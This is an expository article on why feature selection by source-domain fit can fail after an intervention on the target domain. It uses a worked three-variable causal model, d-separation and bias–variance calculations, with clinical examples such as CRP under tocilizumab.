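# Why feature selection that ignores causal structure can fail when the target domain has been intervened on

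## Domains, interventions and causal graphs

Feature selection means choosing which of the measured variables a predictive model will use. The usual approach is to keep the variables that best predict the outcome in the available data. This works well enough when the model is used under conditions similar to those that produced the data. It can fail badly when someone has since intervened on the system, because an intervention can change the relation between a chosen variable and the outcome.

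A symptom can predict an illness well because the illness causes it. If doctors begin to prescribe a drug that suppresses the symptom but does not treat the illness, ill patients will no longer show the symptom, and a model that relies on it will class them as healthy.

Something similar happens with C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood protein that rises with inflammation and that doctors read as a sign of infection. Tocilizumab, an antibody used to treat rheumatoid arthritis and some other inflammatory diseases, blocks the receptor for the signalling molecule interleukin-6 and quickly lowers CRP. Berman, Ben-Ami and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Tocilizumab on Inflammatory Markers*, warn that doctors may therefore misread the laboratory results of a patient with an infection. *Trajectories and predictive significance of inflammatory parameters for clinical outcome*, which followed COVID-19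 patients on tocilizumab, reports that CRP fell after treatment and did not reveal bacterial superinfection, a "diagnostic blind spot". The drug affected procalcitonin, another blood marker, much less, and procalcitonin was still associated with bacterial superinfection. A rise in CRP after treatment also still predicted death. Whether a marker remains useful for a given prediction therefore depends on which relation the intervention changed, and explaining this precisely requires some terms from statistics and the theory of causal graphs.

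### Source and target, features and risk

Let Y be the variable to predict. The source domain is the setting that supplied the training data, which include values of Y. The target domain is the setting in which Y is unobserved and must be predicted. A domain can be a hospital, a year, a laboratory or a drug regime. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) studies this task with complete data from one or more source domains and data from one or more target domains in which only the values of Y are missing. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier version that adds a small number of target cases with Y known.

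The other measured variables are the candidate features, and a feature set S is the subset that a predictor uses. The risk of a predictor h in a domain is its expected squared error there, E[(Y − h(S))²]. Among all predictors that use S, the one with the lowest risk is the regression function E[Y | S], the average of Y among cases with the same values of S. This follows from splitting the risk of an arbitrary h in two:

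```
E[(Y − h(S))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | S])²] + E[(E[Y | S] − h(S))²]
```

The cross term vanishes because Y − E[Y | S] averages to zero at every value of S. The first term on the right does not depend on h, and the second is zero when h equals the regression function.

The source and target domains each have their own regression function, and source data allow an estimate of only the source function. Where the two functions differ, a predictor trained in the source domain is off by the difference, which Magliacane and colleagues call the transfer bias. Selection by source fit chooses a feature set S by its estimated risk in source data alone, and that risk does not include the transfer bias.

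### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. A variable's descendants are its children, their children and so on.

The small model that runs through what follows has three variables, of which X is a cause of Y and Z is an effect. In the source domain the equations are

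```
X = N_X
Y = X + N_Y
Z = Y + N_Z
```

and the graph is X → Y → Z. The noises are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 0.25. These equations have a direction that ordinary algebra lacks. Y = X + N_Y implies that pushing X up by one unit pushes Y up by one unit. It does not imply that pushing Y up would move X, even though one could rearrange the symbols to put X on the left.

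The assumption that the noises are independent fails when a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable, affects both a feature and Y. Researchers draw this as a double-headed arrow between the feature and Y. The running example has no hidden confounder, and its graph has no loops.

An intervention changes the equations of one or more variables and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) uses a general form in which an affected variable's function, parents and noise distribution may all change. The stability of the other equations is an assumption about the world, and without this or a similar assumption, we could learn nothing about the target domain from source data.

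One way to intervene on Z in the running example is to set it to a fixed value, say 3, for every case. This is called a hard, perfect or surgical intervention, and is written do(Z = 3) in Judea Pearl's notation. The equation for Z becomes Z = 3, which does not contain Y, so the arrow from Y to Z disappears.

A shift is gentler because it keeps the arrow from Y to Z. The new equation is Z = Y + N_Z + δ, with the same δ added to every case. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, illustrate the difference with drug doses. Giving every patient the same dose is a hard intervention. Raising each patient's dose by a fixed amount is a shift, and raising it by a tenth is a scaling. Under both, the dose still depends on whatever made the doctor choose it. *PerturbPFN* (2026), a paper on modelling drug perturbations, also represents an intervention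 as additive shifts, with a strength of zero for every variable that is not a target.

The mechanism that relates Z to Y may also change. Z = 0.2Y + N_Z keeps Y as the only parent of Z but weakens its effect, and Z = −Y + N_Z reverses that effect. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose no longer has the effect it once had. They use "soft intervention" for any replacement of a variable's function that keeps its parents, so the term also covers shifts.

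The boundaries between these kinds of intervention are not sharp. Saha and colleagues represent an intervention by multiplying a variable's old equation by a factor and adding a constant. A factor of one gives a pure shift, and a factor of zero gives a hard intervention, with the constant as the assigned value. The distinction still matters for prediction, because the hard intervention do(Z = 3) removes all the information Z contains about Y, whereas a shift by δ preserves it. Anyone who knew δ could subtract it, but a predictor fitted to source data makes no such correction. The CRP case looks more like a weakened mechanism than a shift, since the patients with bacterial superinfection did not have raised CRP on the drug.

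### The domain indicator

One graph can represent both domains if it includes a node C for the domain, with C = 0 in the source domain and C = 1 in the target domain. An arrow runs from C to each variable whose equation differs between the two. The equation of an affected variable uses the old function when C = 0 and the new function when C = 1, or the assigned value if the intervention is hard. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) shows how such a node covers the different kinds of intervention.

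The device is older than their paper and has also been called a force variable, regime indicator, selection variable and environment variable, among other names. Mooij and colleagues treat C as a random variable, whereas Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, draw it as a square node and give it no probability distribution, because they consider a distribution over labels such as "before COVID-19" and "after COVID-19" not generally useful. Both conventions allow the comparison of interest here, between the distribution of Y given S when C = 0 and the same distribution when C = 1.

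With the domain indicator in place, the running example becomes

```
X = N_X + aC
Y = X + N_Y
Z = Y + N_Z + δC
```

so that the intervention shifts X by a and Z by δ. The arrows are C → X, X → Y, Y → Z and C → Z. Because the intervention only adds constants, it moves the means and leaves the variances and covariances alone.

| Variable | Mean in source (C = 0) | Mean in target (C = 1) | Variance in both |
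|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | a | 1 |
| Y | 0 | a | 2 |
| Z | 0 | a + δ | 2.25 |

This is a numerical version of the first example in Magliacane and colleagues, with X, Y and Z standing for their X1, X2 and X3. Their variables are measurements on a system such as blood cells in mice. The source data come from untreated mice, and the target data come from mice exposed to a drug that directly affects X1 and X3. X2 is missing from the target data. They give no equations, but suppose that the relation between X1 and X2 is about as strong as the one between X2 and X3 and considerably noisier. The coefficients of 1 and the noise variances of 1 and 0.25 follow that description. The additive shift is a simplification, since their example doesn't specify the type of intervention.

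Predicting Y from its cause X is causal prediction, and predicting Y from its effect Z is anti-causal prediction. Most diagnosis from symptoms is anti-causal. According to *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, is likely to carry over less well to new settings when prediction is anti-causal.

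Magliacane and colleagues assume that C has no arrow into Y, and they admit that this is a strong assumption. They argue that if the intervention could change the equation for Y in some unknown way, and no values of Y were observed afterwards, there would generally be no basis for predicting Y.

The arrows also run only outwards from C, which means that no measured variable influences which domain a case belongs to. Mooij and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, for example when a doctor examines a patient before deciding on treatment, so that some measured variables are causes of the intervention. They also warn against misinterpreting what C stands for. Suppose an experimenter gives one group of plants sugar dissolved in water every day and gives the other group nothing. If the first group grows faster, labelling the node "sugar" would attribute to sugar an effect that the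 water may have caused. C is instead like a node labelled "treated group", which covers everything that differed between the groups, intended or not.

In practice, some of the arrows in a causal graph may be unknown. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with skin cancer in two patient populations that differ in skin tone. This difference changes how the disease produces one symptom, but the modeller cannot tell whether the graph should include an arrow from the domain node to another symptom.

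### Open and blocked paths

A path is a route through the graph that follows arrows in either direction and visits no node twice. Whether a path carries information between its ends depends on how the arrows along it meet and which variables the analyst already knows. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) sets out the rules in terms of three arrangements.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in smoking → lung cancer → weight loss. Smokers lose weight more often than non-smokers because they more often have lung cancer. Knowing the middle variable blocks the chain, so if the graph contains no other path between smoking and weight loss, knowing who smoked among people with lung cancer does not help predict weight loss.

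In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives an example in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The path is lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin. Aspirin users therefore have lung cancer more often than other people, although aspirin does not cause it. The association along this path disappears among people with the same smoking status, so knowing the middle variable again blocks the path.

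A collider, by contrast, blocks a path unless the collider or one of its descendants is known. In the same medical example, lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, which gives lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin. When chest pain is unknown, this path creates no association between cancer and aspirin. Now suppose two patients have equally bad chest pain, but only one takes aspirin. The one taking aspirin has the pain in spite of the drug, so a serious cause such as lung cancer is more likely in that patient.

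A set S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. Otherwise the path is open. If S blocks every path between two variables, the two are independent given S, meaning that once S is known, neither gives any further information about the other. This step from graph to probability is the Markov property, and it holds for every structural causal model without loops.

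The converse, that an open path always produces a dependence, is a separate assumption called faithfulness. It can fail when effects cancel. In the running example, two open paths lead from C to Z: the direct arrow and C → X → Y → Z. If δ equals −a, Z has mean zero and variance 2.25 in both domains and is independent of C despite the two paths. Comparing the distribution of Z before and after the intervention would then reveal no change. Researchers usually set exact cancellation aside because it requires a coincidence in the parameter values, but in a small sample an intervention whose effects nearly cancel is just as hard to detect.

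Hospitals differ in their policy for prescribing aspirin, so Subbaswamy and colleagues add a domain node with an arrow into aspirin. This creates the path domain → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer, which combines a collider at aspirin with a fork at smoking. The collider blocks the path as long as the model uses neither aspirin nor its descendant, chest pain. If the model uses either as a feature and smoking is missing from the records, the path opens, and the relation between that feature and lung cancer depends on the hospital.

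*Causality matters in medical imaging* attributes dataset shift in general to unblocked paths between the domain indicator and the variables relevant to the prediction. Its example is a multi-site study in which patients' ages differ between sites. Age affects the image, so the path site → age → image is open, and including age as an input blocks it.

In the running example, two paths connect C with Y: the chain C → X → Y, and C → Z ← Y, which has a collider at Z. A feature set that blocks both paths is a separating set. By the Markov property, the distribution of Y given a separating set is the same in source and target. Any feature set for which this distribution is the same in both domains is an invariant set, whether or not it is separating.

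### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

An older vocabulary sorts differences between domains by which distribution has changed, with no reference to a graph.

- Covariate shift: the distribution of the features changes, and the distribution of Y given the features stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- Label shift: the distribution of Y changes, and the distribution of the features given Y stays the same. A disease is more common at another hospital but produces the same symptoms there.
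- Concept shift: the distribution of Y given the features changes. A revised treatment protocol gives similar patients different outcomes.

Butler and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases in which the distribution of the features stays constant, while Reddy and colleagues use it for any change in the distribution of Y given the features, as we do here. Butler and colleagues also add a fourth type of shift, in which the distribution of Y stays constant but the distribution of the features given Y changes, for example when new imaging equipment makes the same pathology look different.

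Terms such as "covariate shift" and "concept shift" describe how the data changed but may not identify the cause. Barboza and colleagues connect covariate shift with interventions on the causes of the features, and concept shift with interventions on the equation for Y. The second connection is only approximate, as their treatment of confounders shows. Suppose that severely ill patients receive a treatment more often and recover less often, and that severity is not recorded. If severe illness becomes more common, the association between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment's effect has not.

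The right correction for a distribution shift depends on the shift's origin. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The feature distributions differ, so the investigators assume covariate shift and apply the standard correction, reweighting the training cases to resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. The investigators need to recalibrate the measurements instead.

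In the running example, the type of shift depends on the feature set as much as on the intervention. If the drug acts on X alone, so that δ = 0 and a is not zero, there is covariate shift for a model that uses only X, because the mean of X changes but Y still equals X plus the same noise. For a model that uses only Z, this is label shift, because the mean of Y changes but Z still equals Y plus the same noise. If the drug instead acts on Z alone, nothing changes for the model that uses X, but there is concept shift for the model that uses Z, even though the equation for Y is unchanged.

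## Why the best fit in the source domain often comes from effects

A modeller with source data on X, Y and Z can predict Y from X alone, from Z alone or from both. Feature selection methods automate this choice, often among thousands of variables. *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) divides these methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

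### How selection methods score features

A filter scores the features before anyone fits a predictive model. The most common kind ranks them by a measure of association with Y, such as correlation, and keeps the top few. In the running example, Z has a correlation of 0.94 with Y and X has 0.71, so a filter that keeps one feature keeps Z.

A wrapper fits the predictive model to many subsets of the features and compares the estimated errors, usually by cross-validation. Cross-validation holds out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, measures the error on the held-out part, and repeats this with other parts. Trying every subset takes too long when there are many features, so most wrappers add or remove one feature at a time. In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John recommended wrappers because the best subset depends on how the learning algorithm and the training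 set interact.

An embedded method selects features while it fits the model. The lasso, for instance, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features. In the running example, with unlimited source data and X and Z rescaled to equal variance, Z enters the model first as the penalty is lowered from a high level. X enters only when the penalty has fallen to a quarter of the level at which Z entered.

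Researchers once disagreed about whether filters or wrappers are better. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003) showed in *Towards Principled Feature Selection* that neither is inherently superior, because which works better depends on the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Filters, wrappers and embedded methods all score features on source data, which is a weakness when the target domain has been intervened on. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize all three for this in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, and point out that good performance under one training distribution does not guarantee good performance under another.

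Cross-validation tests each model on cases it has not seen, but this does not remove the problem. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, describe leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time, as an almost unbiased estimate of the error on new cases, but these cases come from the same distribution. The held-out patients in a hospital's records had the same drugs available as the patients in the training set, so we cannot learn from their data what a later drug will do to a symptom.

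### Bias, variance and sample size

With unlimited data, leaving out a feature would never improve the fit. Selection is useful with limited data because a model with more features has more coefficients to estimate, and each estimate adds error. For least squares with Gaussian data, we can calculate this added error exactly.

Suppose Y and the k features in S are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the modeller has n source cases and fits no intercept. Then Y equals a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder ε that is independent of them. The variance of ε is σ²_S, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

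With a single feature s of variance v and true coefficient β, the least-squares estimate differs from β by Σsᵢεᵢ / Σsᵢ², summing over n cases, where the noise εᵢ has variance σ²_S. For given feature values, this error has variance σ²_S / Σsᵢ². The average of 1/Σsᵢ² over Gaussian samples is 1/(v(n − 2)). In a new case, the coefficient error shifts the prediction by that error times the new feature value, whose mean square is v. The two v's cancel, so estimating the coefficient adds σ²_S/(n − 2) to the expected squared error.

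For k features the same steps use matrices. Let M be the n × k table of feature values and Σ the covariance matrix of the features:

```
expected source error = σ²_S + σ²_S · trace(Σ · E[(MᵀM)⁻¹])
                      = σ²_S + σ²_S · k/(n − k − 1)
                      = σ²_S · (n − 1)/(n − k − 1)
```

The second line uses the fact that, for Gaussian samples, the average of (MᵀM)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − k − 1). Multiplying by Σ leaves the k × k identity matrix, whose trace is k. Rosset and Tibshirani use this step in their proof and note that the covariances among the features don't affect the result. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) give the formula for any subset of independent Gaussian features and trace it to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

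An additional feature therefore has two effects on the expected error. It lowers σ²_S, or at worst leaves it unchanged, and it raises the factor (n − 1)/(n − k − 1). With 20 cases, the factor is 1.06 for one feature and 2.11 for ten. Suppose that a new feature would cut σ²_S by a fraction r. Comparing the formula for k and k + 1 features shows that adding it lowers the expected error only if

```
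n > k + 1 + 1/r
```

A feature that removes half the remaining error is worth including after only a few cases, while one that removes 1% is worth including after a little over 100.

The modeller does not know σ²_S, but can estimate it from the squared errors in the training data. Multiplying the usual unbiased estimate by the factor gives a selection criterion called Sp, which Rosset and Tibshirani trace to John Tukey in 1967. Cross-validation estimates nearly the same quantity without assuming, as the formula does, that the data are Gaussian. In simulations with 50 features and 100 cases, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the theory was also very accurate for uniformly distributed features, but understated the error that estimation adds for features with long tails.

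Redundant features can also make classifiers less accurate. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, simulated five informative features and a noisy copy of each. The copies contain no information about the class that the originals lack. When they trained a linear classifier on samples of 10 to 100 cases, it predicted worse with the copies than without them.

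The formula applies only when k is at most n − 2. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error is infinite when the number of features is within one of the number of cases, then falls again as more features are added, a pattern known as double descent. In one of their examples, with 40 cases and 100 features, using all 100 gives the lowest expected error if features are added in random order, but the best number is at most 40 if they are added in order of true usefulness. Large models may therefore do well without any selection, but this result too concerns new cases from the training distribution.

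### The running example in numbers

In the running example, the noise in Y has variance 1 and the noise in Z has variance 0.25. With unlimited source data, the best prediction from X is X itself, and its error is the noise in Y, so its risk is 1. The best prediction from Z is 0.889 Z, slightly less than Z because part of any high reading is probably noise. Its risk is 0.222.

Each feature can be treated as a separate reading of Y, with error variance 1 for X and 0.25 for Z. The best combination weights the readings in proportion to the reciprocals of these variances, 1 and 4, which gives 0.2X + 0.8Z. Its risk is the reciprocal of their sum, 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

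Multiplying each risk by the factor for its number of features gives the expected source error at any sample size.

| Feature set | n = 10 | n = 12 | n = 20 | n = 100 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X} | 1.125 | 1.100 | 1.056 | 1.010 | 1 |
| {Z} | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| {X, Z} | 0.257 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.2 |

{Z} has the lowest expected error with 10 cases, and {X, Z} has the lowest with 20. By the rule above, they tie at exactly 12 cases, because adding X to Z cuts the remaining error by a tenth and 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. {X} is never the best set, because it has as many features as {Z} and 4.5 times the error.

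In practice the modeller compares estimated errors, which vary from sample to sample. With about 12 cases, either {Z} or {X, Z} could have the lower estimated error. The gap in error between these sets and {X} is so wide that chance will seldom close it, even with 10 cases.

Magliacane and colleagues explain the same ordering in their version of the example by noting that predicting from the cause alone leads to a larger variance than predicting from the effect alone, and to a larger bias than predicting from both. We can check this by splitting the expected error into three parts. The noise is the 0.2 that remains even with both features and unlimited data. The squared bias is the error added by leaving a feature out, and the variance is the error added by estimating the coefficients. With 10 cases, the parts are as follows.

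| Feature set | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| {Z} | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.250 |
| {X, Z} | 0.2 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.257 |

The remark is correct, but it understates how badly {X} does. In the source domain, the cause alone has more bias and more variance than either {Z} or {X, Z}, so it is the worst choice by every measure available there. The squared bias of {X} is 0.8, compared with zero for {X, Z}. Its variance is 4.5 times that of {Z}, because a coefficient is harder to estimate when more of Y is left unexplained. Its variance is also higher than that of {X, Z}, even though {X} has one fewer coefficient.

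### With more data, selection takes in the effects of Y

As n grows, estimation error disappears and only σ²_S matters. Using all the features is then always among the best choices, since a feature that adds no information gets a coefficient of zero. A smaller set usually does equally well. The smallest set that makes all the other features uninformative about Y is the Markov blanket of Y, sometimes called the Markov boundary. In a causal graph without hidden confounders, it consists of Y's parents, its children and the children's other parents.

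The rules for open and blocked paths explain why these variables belong to the Markov blanket. A child of Y belongs because no other variable can block the arrow between it and Y. The child's other parents belong because they help interpret the child, as aspirin use helps interpret chest pain in the lung cancer example.

Predicting Y requires no variables beyond its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Any path from a more distant variable must reach Y through a parent or a child. If it comes through a parent, that parent is the middle of a chain or a fork, so knowing it blocks the path. If it comes through a child that is the middle of a chain, knowing the child blocks the path. Otherwise the child is a collider between Y and another of its parents, and knowing that other parent blocks the path.

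Koller and Sahami (1996) brought this idea into feature selection in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*. They proposed dropping a feature if it adds little or nothing to the information in the remaining ones, and gave an efficient algorithm that approximates this rule. Kohavi and John had separately called a feature "strongly relevant" if it carries information about Y that no other feature supplies, and "weakly relevant" if it is informative but redundant. Tsamardinos and Aliferis connected the two lines of work by showing that, when the distribution is faithful to a graph, the strongly relevant features are exactly the members of Y's Markov blanket.

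Aliferis and colleagues give two conditions under which the Markov blanket is the optimal feature set. The learning algorithm must be able to learn the distribution of Y given the blanket, and the loss must be lowest only when that whole distribution is estimated perfectly with the fewest possible variables. To interpret the blanket's members as causes of Y, effects of Y and other causes of those effects, one must also assume faithfulness and rule out hidden confounders.

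The condition on the loss can fail in ordinary problems. Nilsson and colleagues give an example with one feature x between 0 and 1, where the probability that a case belongs to the positive class is x/2. The feature is informative and makes up the whole Markov blanket. Yet the probability never exceeds one half, so a yes-or-no classifier does best by always answering no, and it does not need x. Squared error may not meet the condition either, because the prediction that minimizes it depends only on the mean of Y given the features. An effect that carried information about the spread of Y but none about its mean would not reduce the risk. This cannot happen in linear Gaussian models such as the running example, where every member of the blanket has a nonzero coefficient.

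In such models, every measured child of Y removes some fraction r of the remaining error, even when all the other features are already included. However small r is, adding the child improves the expected fit once the sample size n exceeds k + 1 + 1/r. An indirect effect outside the blanket adds nothing once the blanket is included. A larger source sample therefore makes selection by source fit more likely to include the direct effects of Y. Magliacane and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a related example, in which selection with enough data will generically choose both the cause and the effect.

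When the graph includes the domain indicator C, Y's Markov blanket includes C too. In the running example, C points to Z, which makes it another parent of a child of Y. The best way to predict Y from X and Z therefore depends on whether the intervention has happened. No selection method can detect this dependence from source data, because C is zero in every case.

Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) distinguish the parents of Y from its Markov blanket in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*. They warn that a model built on the blanket will make wrong predictions if someone intervenes on the children of Y. They accept that a modeller may have to use effects anyway, for example to predict a disease from its symptoms. The modeller then implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene on the symptoms.

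Much of the literature blurs this distinction by calling the search for the Markov blanket "causal feature selection". *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) introduces causal feature selection as a search for features that have a direct impact on the outcome, but then defines it as finding the blanket, which also includes effects of the outcome that have no impact on it. A method with "causal" in its name may therefore return {X, Z} in the running example, as the lasso would.

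*Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019), a survey of methods that look for the blanket or part of it, uses stained fingers as an example of this danger. Yellow stains once helped predict lung cancer, but smokers who hide their habit no longer have them, so a model trained on old records would miss these patients. The survey recommends causes such as smoking as more robust features. The stains are an effect of smoking, not of cancer. If the records were accurate about how much each patient smoked, the stains would add nothing and fall outside the blanket. They become useful when smoking is unrecorded or understated. Selection by source fit can therefore pick up an unstable feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of Y.

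### When a cause fits best

The arithmetic does not require effects to fit better than causes. In the running example, the effect fits better because of the noise variances. In other systems the cause may be the better predictor, and selection by source fit would then choose it.

To see how far this objection goes, let the noise in Z have variance v in place of 0.25. With unlimited data the risks become

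```
{X}:     1
{Z}:     2v/(2 + v)
{X, Z}:  v/(1 + v)
```

The cause alone is better than the effect alone if v is greater than 2, that is, if Z is more than twice as noisy as Y. When the noise is equal (v = 1), the risk of {Z} is 0.667, well below that of {X}. Y has the variation in X plus its own, so it varies more than X does, and noise of a given size obscures it less. This advantage comes from coefficients of 1 and would disappear if Y influenced Z only weakly.

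Even when X is the better single feature, selection may still prefer {X, Z}. Adding Z to X lowers the expected error once the sample exceeds v + 3 cases. That threshold is 7 cases for v = 4 and 103 for v = 100, where the correlation between Z and Y is only 0.14. With v = 100, the model would give Z a weight of only 1/101, so a moderate shift in Z would do little harm. Still, when selection chooses the cause X alone, it does so only because the sample is small.

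In some settings, the causes keep their advantage however large the sample. If the measured causes determined Y exactly, the effects would add nothing. When forecasting a future outcome, such as a patient's illness next year, its effects do not exist yet and cannot be among the features. This rules out the symptoms of the illness, but proxies like stained fingers remain a problem.

In all these cases, selecting the cause is a matter of luck, because the selection criterion does not account for a change of domain. In the running example, neither of the shifts a and δ affects the source data. {X, Z} remains the best choice in the target domain if δ is zero, but {X} is far better if δ is large. A method that uses only source data gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same feature set and cannot be right in both.

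## Which relations survive an intervention

A model fitted to source data still works in the target domain if its features relate to Y the same way in both domains. We can tell which feature sets have this property from a causal graph that includes the domain indicator C.

### Invariant and separating sets

A feature set S is invariant if P(Y | S), the distribution of Y given S, is the same in both domains. It is separating if it blocks every path between C and Y. Invariance cannot be checked directly because Y is unobserved in the target domain, but separation can be checked if the graph is known.

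Separation implies invariance in two steps. If S is separating, the Markov property makes C and Y independent given S. Among cases with the same values of S, Y therefore has the same distribution whichever domain they come from:

```
P(Y | S, C = 0) = P(Y | S) = P(Y | S, C = 1)
```

The modeller can estimate the left-hand side from source data and needs the right-hand side for prediction.

We can confirm this for the set {X} from the equations in the running example. The equation Y = X + N_Y does not contain C, and the noise N_Y is independent of both X and C. So among cases with X = 2, Y has mean 2 and variance 1 in both domains, regardless of how the intervention changed X or Z.

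Magliacane and colleagues call this observation trivial and credit it to earlier work. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) asked when a relation found by passive observation would still hold after someone imposed a policy, such as a higher cigarette tax. They represented the policy by an outside variable, which has the same role as C. The distribution of Y given some features is then invariant if those features block every path between the policy variable and Y, or "d-separate" them.

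In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) derived a more general result about treatment effects. They consider applying the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York, and add a node to the graph for each mechanism that differs between the cities. The treatment's effect within each age group carries over if, after the arrows into the treatment are removed, age blocks every path from these nodes to the outcome. When there is no treatment to assign, this result reduces to the statement that separating sets are invariant.

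An invariant set has the same regression function in both domains, so its transfer bias is zero. Magliacane and colleagues conclude that its risk is also the same in both, which would let the modeller estimate the target risk from source data. The risks are equal in the running example, where Y has variance 1 around X at every value of X, but not in general. If the noise grew with X, as in Y = X + X·N_Y, the best prediction from X would still be X in both domains, but its risk would be 1 in the source domain and 1 + a² in the target domain. The risk would rise because the intervention moves cases to values of X where Y is harder to predict.

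Tople and colleagues also require overlap, meaning that feature values that occur in the target domain must also occur in the source domain. A drug that pushed X far beyond its old range might leave the equation for Y unchanged, but source data could not show whether the line continues in the new range.

### The running example under four interventions

The table shows whether each feature set in the running example is invariant. A model with no features predicts the average of Y for every case.

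| Intervention on | No features | {X} | {Z} | {X, Z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | no | yes | no | yes |
| Z only | yes | yes | no | no |
| X and Z | no | yes | no | no |
| Y | no | no | no | no |

When the intervention acts only on X, the only path between C and Y is C → X → Y, and conditioning on X blocks it. Adding Z does no harm because C has no arrow into Z, so Z is not a collider between C and Y.

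Z without X leaves the path open, and P(Y | Z) changes. This may seem odd, since the intervention changed neither the equation for Y nor the equation for Z. The reason is that Z is a noisy reading of Y, so the best prediction lies between the reading and the average of Y. In the source domain that average is zero, and the prediction 0.889 Z is the reading pulled one ninth of the way towards zero. In the target domain the average of Y is a, so the prediction should be pulled towards a instead:

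```
E[Y | Z, C = 1] = a + (8/9)(Z − a) = 0.889 Z + 0.111 a
```

Similarly, a positive medical test result is more likely to be correct in a clinic where the disease is common than in one where it is rare, even if the test works equally well in both.

When the intervention acts only on Z, the path is C → Z ← Y, and the collider blocks it unless the model uses Z. Both {X} and the empty set are therefore invariant, and adding Z to either destroys the invariance. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a case with this structure. Age affects both people's response to a treatment and their language skills, but nobody has recorded age. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire language skills younger. The average effect of the treatment is then the same in both cities, but the effect among people with a given level of skill differs because those people are younger in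 New York.

When the intervention acts on both X and Z, only the feature set {X} leaves both paths blocked, because using X blocks one and leaving out Z keeps the other blocked.

An intervention on Y adds the arrow C → Y. No feature set can block this path, because no variable lies between C and Y, but the size of the resulting error depends on the features used. If the intervention adds a constant c to Y, a source predictor based on X is off by c, one based on both features is off by 0.2c, and one based on Z is off by c/9. Z is the more reliable feature here because it is an effect of Y and shifts when Y does, while X stays the same.

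The "yes" entries follow from the arrows alone, so they hold for hard interventions, shifts and changed mechanisms alike. The "no" entries can fail for particular parameter values. When the intervention shifts X by a and Z by δ, the best prediction from Z becomes

```
E[Y | Z, C = 1] = 0.889 Z + (a − 8δ)/9
```

If a = 8δ, the two shifts cancel and {Z} is invariant even though it blocks neither path. Kostin and colleagues note that invariance implies separation only under the faithfulness assumption, which rules out such exact cancellations.

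### An effect that the intervention spares

In the table, {X} is invariant under every intervention except one on Y itself. This fits the common recommendation to predict Y from its causes. Tople and colleagues support it by arguing that a model based on the parents of Y withstands any change in the distribution of the features, as long as the relation between the parents and Y stays the same. If all the causes are measured, as they assume, the parents are a safe choice, but another safe set of features may predict Y much better.

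Suppose Y has a second effect, W = Y + N_W, where N_W has variance 0.25. The intervention shifts X and Z as before but does not act directly on W. The set {X, W} is separating. X blocks the path C → X → Y, and the collider at Z blocks the path C → Z ← Y because the model uses neither Z nor a descendant of Z. We can compute the risks by treating each feature as a separate measurement of Y, with precision 1 for X and 4 for each effect.

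| Feature set | Source risk | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| {X} | 1 | yes |
| {X, W} | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | yes |
| {X, Z, W} | 1/(1 + 4 + 4) = 0.111 | no |

A modeller who uses only the cause has five times the risk of one who also uses W, and is no better protected against the intervention. Selection by source fit makes the opposite mistake of including Z. With unlimited source data, it selects all three features and gives Z a weight of 4/9, so its predictions change when Z shifts. With between 5 and 20 source cases, the set {Z, W}, which omits the cause, has the lowest expected error.

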